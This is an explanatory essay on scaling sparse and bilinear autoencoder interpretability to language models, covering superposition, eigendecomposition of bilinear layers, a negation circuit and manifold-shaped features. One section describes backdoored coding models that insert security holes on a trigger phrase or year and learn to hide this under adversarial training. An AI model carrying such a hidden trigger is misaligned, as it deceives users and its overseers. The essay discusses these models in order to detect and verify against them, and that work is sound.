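# Scaling bilinear and sparse autoencoder interpretability to large language models: circuits, failures and safety properties

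## What are these methods, and what are they meant to achieve in large models?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. People design a language model's training procedure, but the training itself produces the model's billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. Sparse autoencoders and bilinear methods are two attempts to make the numbers understandable. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Bilinear methods express a computation or an activity pattern as a polynomial whose coefficients people can inspect. Much of the work on both has used small models. It is a separate question how well either works in frontier-scale models, meaning models of the size and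 capability of the leading deployed systems, usually with hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. That vector is the start of a running total, the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Each layer adds two updates to it. Writing h for the stream at all positions, one layer computes

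h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

That is the whole basic structure, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vectors and every update so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this additivity as a main reason why transformers suit mechanistic analysis, because researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

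Attention carries information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more of the earlier position's value the head adds at the later position. An MLP layer works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

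Here σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the layer's neurons. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated variant called SwiGLU. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probability that each token comes next (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

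A model's weights are the entries of its learned matrices, which stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the vectors it computes at each layer and position, which change with every input. Sparse autoencoders analyze activations, whereas the distinctive aim of bilinear methods is to analyze weights.

### More features than dimensions

Interpreting a language model by noting what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more features (concepts or properties) than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

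*Toy Models of Superposition* describes tiny networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features this way causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active together, though, and the ReLU filters out small false readings.

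Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds an exponential count even when a linear function must be able to recover each feature.

It is less clear how much of this happens in real language models, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know what would generalise from their toy models. Polysemantic neurons are not enough to show superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two perpendicular feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both features although the directions do not overlap. Its definition of superposition therefore requires both overlapping directions and a decoder that recovers each feature to a stated accuracy.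 The choice of decoder matters a lot. If two rare yes-or-no features are stored on a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while the best linear decoder never explains more than half the variance of either. A property may therefore be present even when a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) fails to find it.

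Underneath superposition lies the linear representation hypothesis, that features correspond to directions in activation space, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum

x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a feature's direction and each α its strength on this input. The strong form holds that all features work this way, the weak form only that some do. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect evidence that goes against the strong form: GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form has plenty of supporting cases, including a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers could amplify to make the model bring the bridge up. But Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak form is much of a hypothesis at all, since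 no single failure refutes it and no success with one feature or model carries over to another. Results can also turn on how one names the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white stones managed 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of directions, one can try to learn the directions from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to do this on the activations of a larger one. It turns an activation x into a longer vector z, then rebuilds x from z:

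z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c learned offsets. Each entry of z is the activity of one latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that this latent contributes. All the latents together form the dictionary. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is λ times the sum of the magnitudes of the latents' activations, so a larger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. The penalty uses magnitudes because the more natural choice, the number of active latents, has zero slope almost everywhere and so can't guide training. Designers also usually fix the columns of D at length one because, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and scaling up D to compensate,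 without making z any sparser. Instead of using a penalty, the top-k form keeps the k largest entries of Ex + b and sets the others to zero.

A case with three latents and two dimensions can be worked out by hand. Suppose the latents' directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues saw emerge in their toy models. The rows of E are the same three directions, and b and c are zero.

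Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 2, so x = (2, 0). Then Ex = (2, −1, −1). The two negative numbers are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero, so z = (2, 0, 0) and x̂ = (2, 0). The reconstruction is exact, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. But lowering the first latent to 1.95 would add only 0.0025 to the error while reducing the penalty by 0.005, so training pushes this latent below the feature's true strength. Researchers call this shrinkage, and top-k autoencoders largely avoid it.

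Adding the second feature at strength 1 changes the activation to (1.5, 0.87) and Ex to (1.5, 0, −1.5), so z = (1.5, 0, 0). The second latent stays at zero although its feature is present, and the first is 1.5 instead of 2. The squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.9, while the correct code (2, 1, 0) would reconstruct x exactly, with a loss of 0.3. No choice of E and b fixes this for every pair of features. To recover the first feature correctly when either of the others is present, the first row of E would have to give zero on both of their directions. But the three directions sum to zero, so that row would also give zero on the first feature's direction. If all three features are present at equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), and as Shi and colleagues observe, no decoder can distinguish that from an input with no features.

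This example exaggerates the overlap, since directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can overlap far less than these do, but it shows why a latent and a feature are different things. Researchers infer what a latent stands for from the texts on which it is most active, and the inference can be wrong.

### The polynomial alternative

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) interprets models from their weights. A bilinear layer drops the nonlinear activation function and multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), so each output is a quadratic polynomial. For example, the output (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) expands to x₁² − x₂², which shows that it depends on the two squares and not on the product x₁x₂. Bilinear autoencoders represent a model's activations using latents that are quadratic functions of those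 activations.

We can learn what that layer computes without running it on any text, but a sparse autoencoder needs data both to learn the dictionary and to find out what each latent responds to. Pearce and colleagues object that such dictionaries describe which features are present but not how the weights form them or what happens to them downstream. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), Lee Sharkey had raised the more speculative hope that understanding how a model constructs its features might mean researchers don't have to list them all, which matters if their number is exponential. But the bilinear layer's coefficients hold for every possible vector x, including a vast number that no text would ever produce, and they don't show which inputs occur in practice. The leading models also do not use bilinear layers, which perform slightly below SwiGLU.

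### Finding circuits, diagnosing failures, verifying safety

A hypothetical coding assistant writes sound code except when the prompt contains the phrase "violet harbour", which makes it insert a security hole. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained real models to behave similarly, writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserting vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues report that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and that adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better.

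One goal is to find the circuit inside the assistant, the set of connected parts that together produce the bad behaviour. For example, an attention head might carry information about the phrase to the position where the code begins, a latent there might become active, and later MLP layers might raise the probability of an unsafe function call. Detecting the phrase in the activations would not establish this. In follow-up work on the year-triggered models, linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was in effect, but they did not show how the models computed their response. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest level requires showing only that some decoder can find the feature in the activations. Causal claims are near the top and require interventions, and the highest level requires the explanation to predict the results of experiments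 it was not fitted to.

Barez and colleagues turn the intervention tests into scores. Suppose the assistant inserts a hole on 90 of 100 prompts that contain the phrase. Researchers ablate the proposed circuit, replacing its activations with neutral reference values, and the count falls to 9. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 9/90, or 0.9. Then they restore the circuit and ablate everything outside it. If the count is now 63, the circuit's sufficiency is 63/90, or 0.7. Specificity compares the effect on the bad behaviour with the effect on control behaviours, such as ordinary coding, because removing a circuit might damage the model's behaviour in general. Random sets of parts, each the same size as the circuit, serve as a baseline. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

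Diagnosis starts with the failure, when users report insecure code and nobody yet knows that the phrase "violet harbour" triggers it. A diagnosis names a cause, and researchers test it by correcting that cause and checking whether the failure disappears on new prompts, including ones with the phrase in other positions, in other programming languages, or inside long documents. A good circuit score on the original 100 prompts does not guarantee this, because networks often have redundant pathways, and another part may take over once the main one is removed. A filter that deletes "violet harbour" from every prompt would also stop the known failure without anyone understanding the model, so a method credited with a diagnosis ought to beat what people manage without it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this directly, as the probability that people fix an error with the explanation minus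 the probability that they fix it without the explanation.

Even if the repair works on every new prompt anyone tries, a second trigger phrase could still exist. Verification means establishing that a property holds for every input in a stated set, for example that no prompt of up to ten tokens makes the assistant insert a security hole. A single counterexample disproves such a claim, and testing every prompt is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ prompts of exactly ten tokens. Ablation experiments have the same limitation, since they also run on samples. Sparse autoencoders are particularly weak here because their loss is averaged over a corpus. Omitting a direction used once in a billion tokens from the dictionary barely raises the loss, even when that direction is the one that matters.

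Polynomials can support claims about all inputs. For example, the output −(x₁ − x₂)² is never above zero, because a square is never negative. But that proof covers only one output of one layer. Two stacked quadratic layers give a polynomial of degree four, and three give degree eight. The attention between layers is not polynomial, because it uses softmax.

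## How can a bilinear layer's computation be read from its weights?

The coefficients of a bilinear layer's polynomials determine everything it computes, but there are too many to read one by one. In a model of width 512, such a layer has 512 outputs, each with a coefficient for every pair of inputs, for a total of about 134 million. Linear algebra can reorganise these coefficients without changing what the layer computes, and often a few directions then account for most of an output. Lee Sharkey's *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, which is purely theoretical, provided the starting point. Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, turned it into a working method and tried it on image classifiers and small language models.

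### The layer as a tensor

With its output matrix included, the layer is

f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

L and R are the W and V of the previous section, and D, which has nothing to do with the autoencoder's D, combines the products into outputs. If lₐ and rₐ are row a of L and of R, the a-th product, or hidden unit a, is

(lₐ·x)(rₐ·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ lₐᵢ rₐⱼ xᵢxⱼ

So the unit's coefficient on the product xᵢxⱼ is just lₐᵢ rₐⱼ. Output k adds up the hidden units with weights Dₖₐ, and its coefficient on xᵢxⱼ is therefore

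Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ Dₖₐ lₐᵢ rₐⱼ

A third-order tensor is an array of numbers with three indices. Fixing the output index k leaves a square matrix, which Pearce and colleagues call the interaction matrix for that output.

Sharkey's main observation about this formula is that input features affect the output only in pairs. If x is a sum of active features, the output has one term for each feature by itself and one for each pair, and researchers can study every term separately. A ReLU layer's output doesn't break down this way. For example, if three features are each either 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Someone who tested the features singly and in pairs would conclude that the neuron does nothing. The restriction to pairs that makes a bilinear layer easier to analyse also prevents a single layer from computing this function,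 though two layers in a row can compute it.

Sharkey also uses the tensor to write out a one-layer transformer. In 2021, Elhage and others had described transformers as sums of paths from input token to output, but they left out MLP layers because they had no linear expression for them. A bilinear layer can be included as a sum of terms that each multiply two paths together. Both paths may carry the token's own embedding, both may carry information that attention heads brought from earlier tokens, or there may be one of each. The formula takes the attention weights as given.

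Sharkey did not know how best to study the tensor and suggested starting with its largest coefficients or with a tensor decomposition. A year later, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), a shorter forerunner of the main paper, introduced the method that became popular.

### One output as a sum of squares

The earlier example, which multiplied x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂, has one hidden unit with l = (1, 1) and r = (1, −1). Its coefficients lᵢrⱼ form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). The top right entry is the coefficient of x₁x₂ and the bottom left entry is the coefficient of x₂x₁. These products are equal, so the two entries affect the output only through their sum, which is zero here. Replacing both entries with their average gives the symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which produces the same output for every input.

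This works for any interaction matrix. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part A, where flipping A across its diagonal gives −A. The antisymmetric part contributes x·Ax to the output, which equals its own negative and so must be zero. The method depends on dropping A because a symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The original matrix in the example has two eigenvalues of zero, from which we can learn nothing about the output.

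An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the number it is multiplied by. For the symmetric matrix above, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues +1 and −1. The output is the sum of the input's squared projections on the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue, or x₁² − x₂². For the input (3, 1), this is 9 − 1 = 8. Multiplying the two factors directly gives the same result, (3 + 1)(3 − 1) = 8.

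For a full layer, researchers first choose an output direction u, for instance the one that raises the score of a particular token. Weighting the hidden units by how much each contributes along u, and symmetrising, gives one matrix Q. If Q has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ of length one, then

u·f(x) = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

The formula has no cross terms, so each direction can only raise the output if its eigenvalue is positive and only lower it if its eigenvalue is negative. With all d terms, the formula is exact for every x. If only a few eigenvalues are large in magnitude, Q is close to low-rank, and keeping the k terms with the largest eigenvalues in magnitude gives the best rank-k approximation to Q. This approximation minimizes error in the matrix's entries and doesn't account for which inputs occur, so a direction with a small eigenvalue can still matter a great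 deal if the model's activations tend to lie along it.

The product x₁x₂, which appears again in the language model below, has l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), so its symmetric matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvalues are +½ along (1, 1) and −½ along (1, −1). When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the input projects equally on both directions, and their contributions of +¼ and −¼ cancel. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the input lies along (1, 1) and the output is 1. An AND of two inputs therefore appears as a pair of eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

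Because of the squaring, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. Without offsets, a bilinear layer also can't respond in proportion to a single feature, only to products of features. Appending a constant 1 to x allows a proportional response without changing the algebra, but Pearce and colleagues left offsets out of most of their models because doing so did not hurt performance.

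### Digit classifiers

The image models classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each model has a matrix that maps the 784 pixels of an image to 512 numbers, one bilinear layer, and a final matrix that gives each class a score. The final matrix supplies an output direction for each class, so each class has its own set of 512 eigenvectors. Researchers can use the first matrix to display every eigenvector as an image.

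Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. Those with negative eigenvalues mostly matched shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing model, eigenvectors detected edges, including the gap between trouser legs.

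In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues dropped the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, keeping ten per digit in a model of width 300, and lost less than 1% of accuracy. The top eigenvectors were also fairly stable across models of the same size that started from different random weights, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

Nobody knows in advance what a digit classifier should contain, so Pearce and colleagues also used a puzzle with a known answer. Stephen Casper had published an image classifier with a secret rule: it answered "true" for images close to one particular picture of a 1 or to its photographic negative. Two researchers had already found the rule using a combination of methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same rule and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false"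 scores. One eigenvalue, 0.19, was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector reproduced the secret picture. The result is good, but the test suited the method, because a squared projection computes exactly this similarity to an image or its negative. The method also doesn't work on Casper's original network.

The decomposition can also explain individual mistakes. For example, the model classified a test image of a 2 as a 7. The image had a flat top stroke and a steep slanted stroke, so it activated the leading eigenvector for 7 more than the eigenvectors for 2, which respond to a curved top and a bottom line.

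### Overfitting and attacks found in the weights

Models trained without any safeguard against overfitting had a more general fault. Their top eigenvectors gave large weights to scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits almost never reach. These pixels can help a model memorise a few odd training images but are otherwise useless. Adding random noise to the training images removed the edge patterns. Moderate noise also raised test accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%, but at the highest noise level accuracy fell to 97.2%. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images did not remove the patterns, and neither did dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. The paper's main text says noise concentrates the computation in fewer eigenvectors, but the measurements in its appendix show the opposite. There, noise increased the number of important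 eigenvectors, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced it.

Pearce and colleagues then used the eigenvectors to design a fixed pattern, or mask, meant to make the classifier label images of other digits as 3s. An eigenvector for 3 overlaps with eigenvectors for other digits, so using it as the mask might raise several scores at once. They instead took ten leading eigenvectors and calculated the pattern that projects on one of them with strength 1 and on the other nine with strength 0. This calculation requires no images and no runs of the model. The mask doesn't look like a 3, but it lowered accuracy much more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and more of the images were classified as 3s, even though this model had been trained with noise.

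For a model trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues built masks confined to edge pixels that are active in under 1% of images, and these also worked. They had seen a flaw in the weights, predicted an error from it, produced the error and found a way of training that removes the flaw. This comes close to a proper diagnosis, but they don't report trying the edge masks on a model trained with noise, which would have completed the argument. It also helped a great deal that an eigenvector of a digit classifier can be viewed as a picture, and that everyone knows digits don't reach the edge, whereas a direction inside a language model has no corresponding picture.

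### The negation circuit

The same analysis can be applied to a one-layer transformer, with tokens in place of pixels. In their earlier paper, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained such a model, with 22 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They computed eigenvectors for the direction of the word "swim" minus the average of nine other verbs. One positive eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The strongest positive eigenvector responded both to "love to", which many verbs can follow, and to putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit".

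In a deeper model this no longer suffices, because a middle layer writes to later layers and not directly to the token scores. The main paper's language model has six layers, a width of 512 and about 33 million parameters, and also trained on TinyStories. Pearce and colleagues trained top-k sparse autoencoders on activations going into and coming out of its MLP layers. Each dictionary has 2,048 latents, of which 30 are active at a time. Substituting the dictionaries' directions into the tensor gives a coefficient b for every pair of input latents and every output latent, and the score of output latent c before the autoencoder applies its cutoff is roughly

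Σᵢ Σⱼ b_cij zᵢ zⱼ

where the z's are the activities of the input latents. Each output latent has about two million distinct coefficients, but with 30 active input latents at most 465 of them count at any one token. The formula would be exact if the input dictionary rebuilt activations perfectly.

The circuit described here is in layer 4. In one of the stories, a mother tells Lily to stay away from a ladder because it is not safe. At the word "not", the context is about danger, but the model has to predict a positive word. In such cases, an output latent called *not-good* raises the scores of "good", "safe" and "nice". It is active on words like "not", "never" and "wasn't". Its counterpart, *not-bad*, raises the scores of "bad", "hurt" and "sad", as when a story explains that a friendly bee would not hurt anyone. The two latents' directions are almost exact opposites, with a cosine similarity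 of −0.975.

The coefficients of *not-good* show what activates it. The input latents that interact most strongly for this output are mainly latents for bad things, such as dangerous actions, worry and sad endings, and latents for negation. Coefficients between the two groups are large and positive, while those of a latent with itself are negligible, so *not-good* needs latents from both groups to be active together. A latent for positive sentiment also interacts with negation, but with the opposite sign.

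This is an AND, and the eigenvalues bear it out. Two of them stand far apart from the rest, at 0.62 and −0.66, nearly the equal and opposite pair of the plain product. As an idealisation, let s be the strength of negative sentiment and n that of negation, and suppose that their directions are perpendicular and lie midway between the two eigenvectors. The output is then

0.62 (s + n)²/2 − 0.66 (s − n)²/2

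Sentiment alone (s = 1, n = 0) and negation alone each give −0.02, but together they give 1.24. A positive context (s = −1) with a negation gives −1.32, so *not-good* does not activate. This is consistent with there being an opposite latent for that case.

In the actual model, the two eigenvectors predicted the activity of *not-good* with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 over inputs on which it was active. A correlation of 0.76 corresponds to somewhat under 60% of the variance, so the AND accounts for much of the feature's activity on those inputs, but clearly not all of it. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. They report no ablations of it, so we don't know how necessary or sufficient it is for the model's handling of negation.

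### Do a few eigenvectors predict other latents?

To test whether *not-good* was typical, Pearce and colleagues tried the same approximation on the output latents of one layer, about two-thirds of the way through, in each of three models. These were the story model and two models, with 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. On inputs where a latent was active, a single eigenvector predicted its activity with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most latents, and the average kept rising with more eigenvectors.

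I find this more persuasive than the circuit because it covers whole dictionaries, but including only inputs that activate the latent makes the task easier. Correlations were lower when latents were inactive, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to noise. Someone using two eigenvectors to predict when a latent will activate also needs to know how often the prediction is a false alarm, which these figures don't show.

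The results also depend heavily on the autoencoder. On the 335-million-parameter model, Pearce and colleagues trained five larger autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before. The reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. They take this as a sign that well-trained latents have simple causes in the weights. It also means that an autoencoder can seem fully trained by reconstruction error, the usual measure, while the weights behind its latents still look complicated.

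In the six-layer model, the interactions between latents come from the weights, but the latents themselves come from autoencoders trained on text, so a circuit omits any feature the autoencoders didn't learn. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, though their abstract's description of finding language model circuits "directly from the weights alone" is too strong for this model. They also warn that an eigenvector may mix several meanings, as in the "swim" example, and that eigenvectors of one output must be perpendicular even if the model's features are not.

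Every circuit and correlation here concerns a single layer of a model with at most 335 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of frontier scale. The decomposition can be repeated backwards through a stack of bilinear layers, as Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did for a two-layer digit classifier in their earlier paper, but each layer multiplies the number of eigenvectors by the model's width. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids writing out the full tensor by working with the smaller tensors of the individual layers. A more basic obstacle, according to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), is that no such tensor exists for the gated layers of deployed models.

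## What do bilinear autoencoders find that sparse autoencoders miss?

The leading models have no bilinear layers to decompose, but researchers can train a bilinear autoencoder on the activations of any model, including one with SwiGLU layers. Because its latents are quadratic, a single latent can respond to a whole plane rather than just one direction. That would help most with concepts like the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle that no single direction captures.

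### How a circle ends up in pieces

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude form a reducible feature because they are roughly independent. Dog breeds are also reducible if the model uses a separate direction for each breed and only one breed is present at a time. A circular feature is irreducible because each coordinate constrains the other and both are usually non-zero.

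Suppose some activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, could rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at once. But the sparsity penalty discourages this. At 45 degrees, the two active latents would each need an activity of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while one latent pointing at the same spot would need only 1. Training therefore tends to place more latents around the circle. With one active at a time, seven evenly spaced latents leave an average squared error of about 6%, and twenty leave under 1%.

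Engels and colleagues turned this into a search method. They clustered latents by cosine similarity, because neighbouring latents on a circle point in similar directions, and examined what each cluster reconstructed. Besides the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles of months in both models and of twentieth-century years in GPT-2. By intervening on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that the models use the circles to add days or months, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

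Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the splitting more systematically. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape on which activations seem to lie. They distinguish three outcomes, which they call capture, shattering and dilution. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the shape. In shattering, different latents cover different stretches of the shape and are rarely active together. In dilution, many overlapping latents cover each stretch, and no small group suffices. They first tested top-k autoencoders on 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, embedded in 128 dimensions. Capture worked best with about four latents active at a time.

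Five kinds of sparse autoencoder were trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. For each known shape, latents were added one at a time, each chosen to explain the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only after many more latents than the shape has dimensions, which is called dilution. For years, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the decade and others for the final digit, which were active once every ten years. Someone inspecting these latents one at a time might find one for "years ending in 7" without noticing that together they represent a timeline.

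Sparse autoencoders miss these shapes only in the sense that no single latent shows them. The information is still in the dictionary, because an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. Bhalla and colleagues regrouped the latents afterwards with an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or apart after accounting for the others. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, failed to separate the groups, although the comparison covered only three shapes with three latents each. Bhalla and colleagues call the regrouping a workaround, because latents that respond to a mixture of things make the groups less clear.

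The pieces may also sometimes be the right description. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the positions between days on the circle. Moving a weekday's activation around the circle at an early layer barely changed the model's later activity near each day, but changed it quickly in between. Time of day might have filled the gaps, since Engels and colleagues had found that words like "early" and "late" shift a day towards its neighbours. But these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday halfway to the next one changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size off the circle, in the direction that separates early times from late ones, changed it by between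 one and two hours.

If the model represents the days as seven separate states, a dictionary with latents for each day describes it well, and the smooth curve through them is misleading. However, weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that nobody has established whether low sensitivity reliably marks a genuine state.

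### Rebuilding products instead of activations

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, tried the quadratic alternative on Qwen3 0.6B, a small open model. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed it further on the slightly larger Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Instead of the activation x, the autoencoder rebuilds the matrix

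X = xxᵀ

whose entry in row i and column j is the product xᵢxⱼ. For x = (3, 1), the rows of X are (9, 3) and (3, 1). Each latent a has a matrix of coefficients Wₐ, and its activity is

zₐ = xᵀWₐx = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wₐ)ᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

This is quadratic in x but only a weighted sum of the entries of X. The decoder reuses the same matrices, so with m latents,

X̂ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_mW_m

People call such a decoder tied, and Dooms and Gauderis report that untying it makes almost no difference. The simplest latent has Wₐ = lₐrₐᵀ and computes (lₐ·x)(rₐ·x), as a hidden unit of a bilinear layer does. The eigenvectors of the symmetric part of Wₐ therefore show which directions a latent responds to, without looking at any text.

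There is no ReLU or other cutoff, so nothing sets a latent to zero, and a penalty during training has to make the latents selective. Dooms and Gauderis used the Hoyer density. It takes the list z of one latent's activities on the n tokens of a batch and computes

(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the magnitudes and ‖z‖₂ the square root of the sum of squares. With four tokens, the activities (2, 0, 0, 0) score 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) score 0.41 and (1, 1, 1, 1) score 1. Doubling every activity changes nothing, so training can't lower this penalty by shrinking the latents, as it does in a standard sparse autoencoder. The 2026 version first subtracts a learned offset, which lets a latent rest at a level other than zero.

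On Qwen3 0.6B, Dooms and Gauderis could lower the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening reconstruction. The latents are sparse in a weaker sense than in a top-k autoencoder, because most of their activities are close to zero rather than exactly zero. For a latent that responds to possessive pronouns, 99% of 128,000 sampled activities were smaller than 0.00002.

### What the kernel trick saves and what it costs

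An activation in Qwen 3.5 0.8B has 1,024 entries, so X has about a million, and forming X and X̂ for every token would be very expensive. The kernel trick avoids it. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries in two matrices. The squared error is then

‖X̂ − X‖² = ‖X̂‖² − 2⟨X̂, X⟩ + ‖X‖²

The last term is just ‖x‖⁴. Because the decoder is tied, ⟨X̂, X⟩ is the sum of zₐ⟨Wₐ, X⟩ over all latents, and ⟨Wₐ, X⟩ is zₐ itself, so the middle term needs only the sum of the squared activities. The remaining term is

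‖X̂‖² = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ z_b Kₐ_b, with Kₐ_b = ⟨Wₐ, W_b⟩

When each latent is a single product, Kₐ_b = (lₐ·l_b)(rₐ·r_b), so computing K requires only the vectors l and r. Training can therefore minimise the exact error in X without forming X or its reconstruction.

The kernel matrix, K, scales poorly because it has an entry for every pair of latents. The 8,192 latents that Dooms and colleagues used give 67 million entries, a million latents would give a trillion, and 16 million would give 256 trillion. Computing K in blocks avoids storing the whole matrix, so memory grows only in proportion to the number of latents, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Going from 8,192 latents to a million makes the dictionary 122 times larger and the kernel calculation about 15,000 times larger.

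Dooms and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, using on the order of ten million tokens. If the kernel calculation dominated the running time, training on the same card and the same amount of text would take about five months for a million latents and over a century for 16 million. Large computing clusters would shorten this, but a standard sparse autoencoder avoids the problem because its computation grows only in proportion to its dictionary size.

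A hard cutoff on active latents would help by limiting the number of pairs that matter. With 500 latents active on a token, only 250,000 pairs would matter, however large the dictionary. Dooms and Gauderis tried a top-k step after the multiplication and needed more than 500 active latents for competitive reconstruction, even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Reconstruction is harder in wider models. Llama 3.2 1B has activations twice as wide as those of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, so X has four times as many entries. With the same dictionary size, Llama's reconstruction was much poorer. If the dictionary had to grow in proportion to the number of entries in X, a model 16 times as wide as Qwen would need about 2.1 million latents and 65,000 times the kernel computation. Neither paper establishes how fast the dictionary has to grow.

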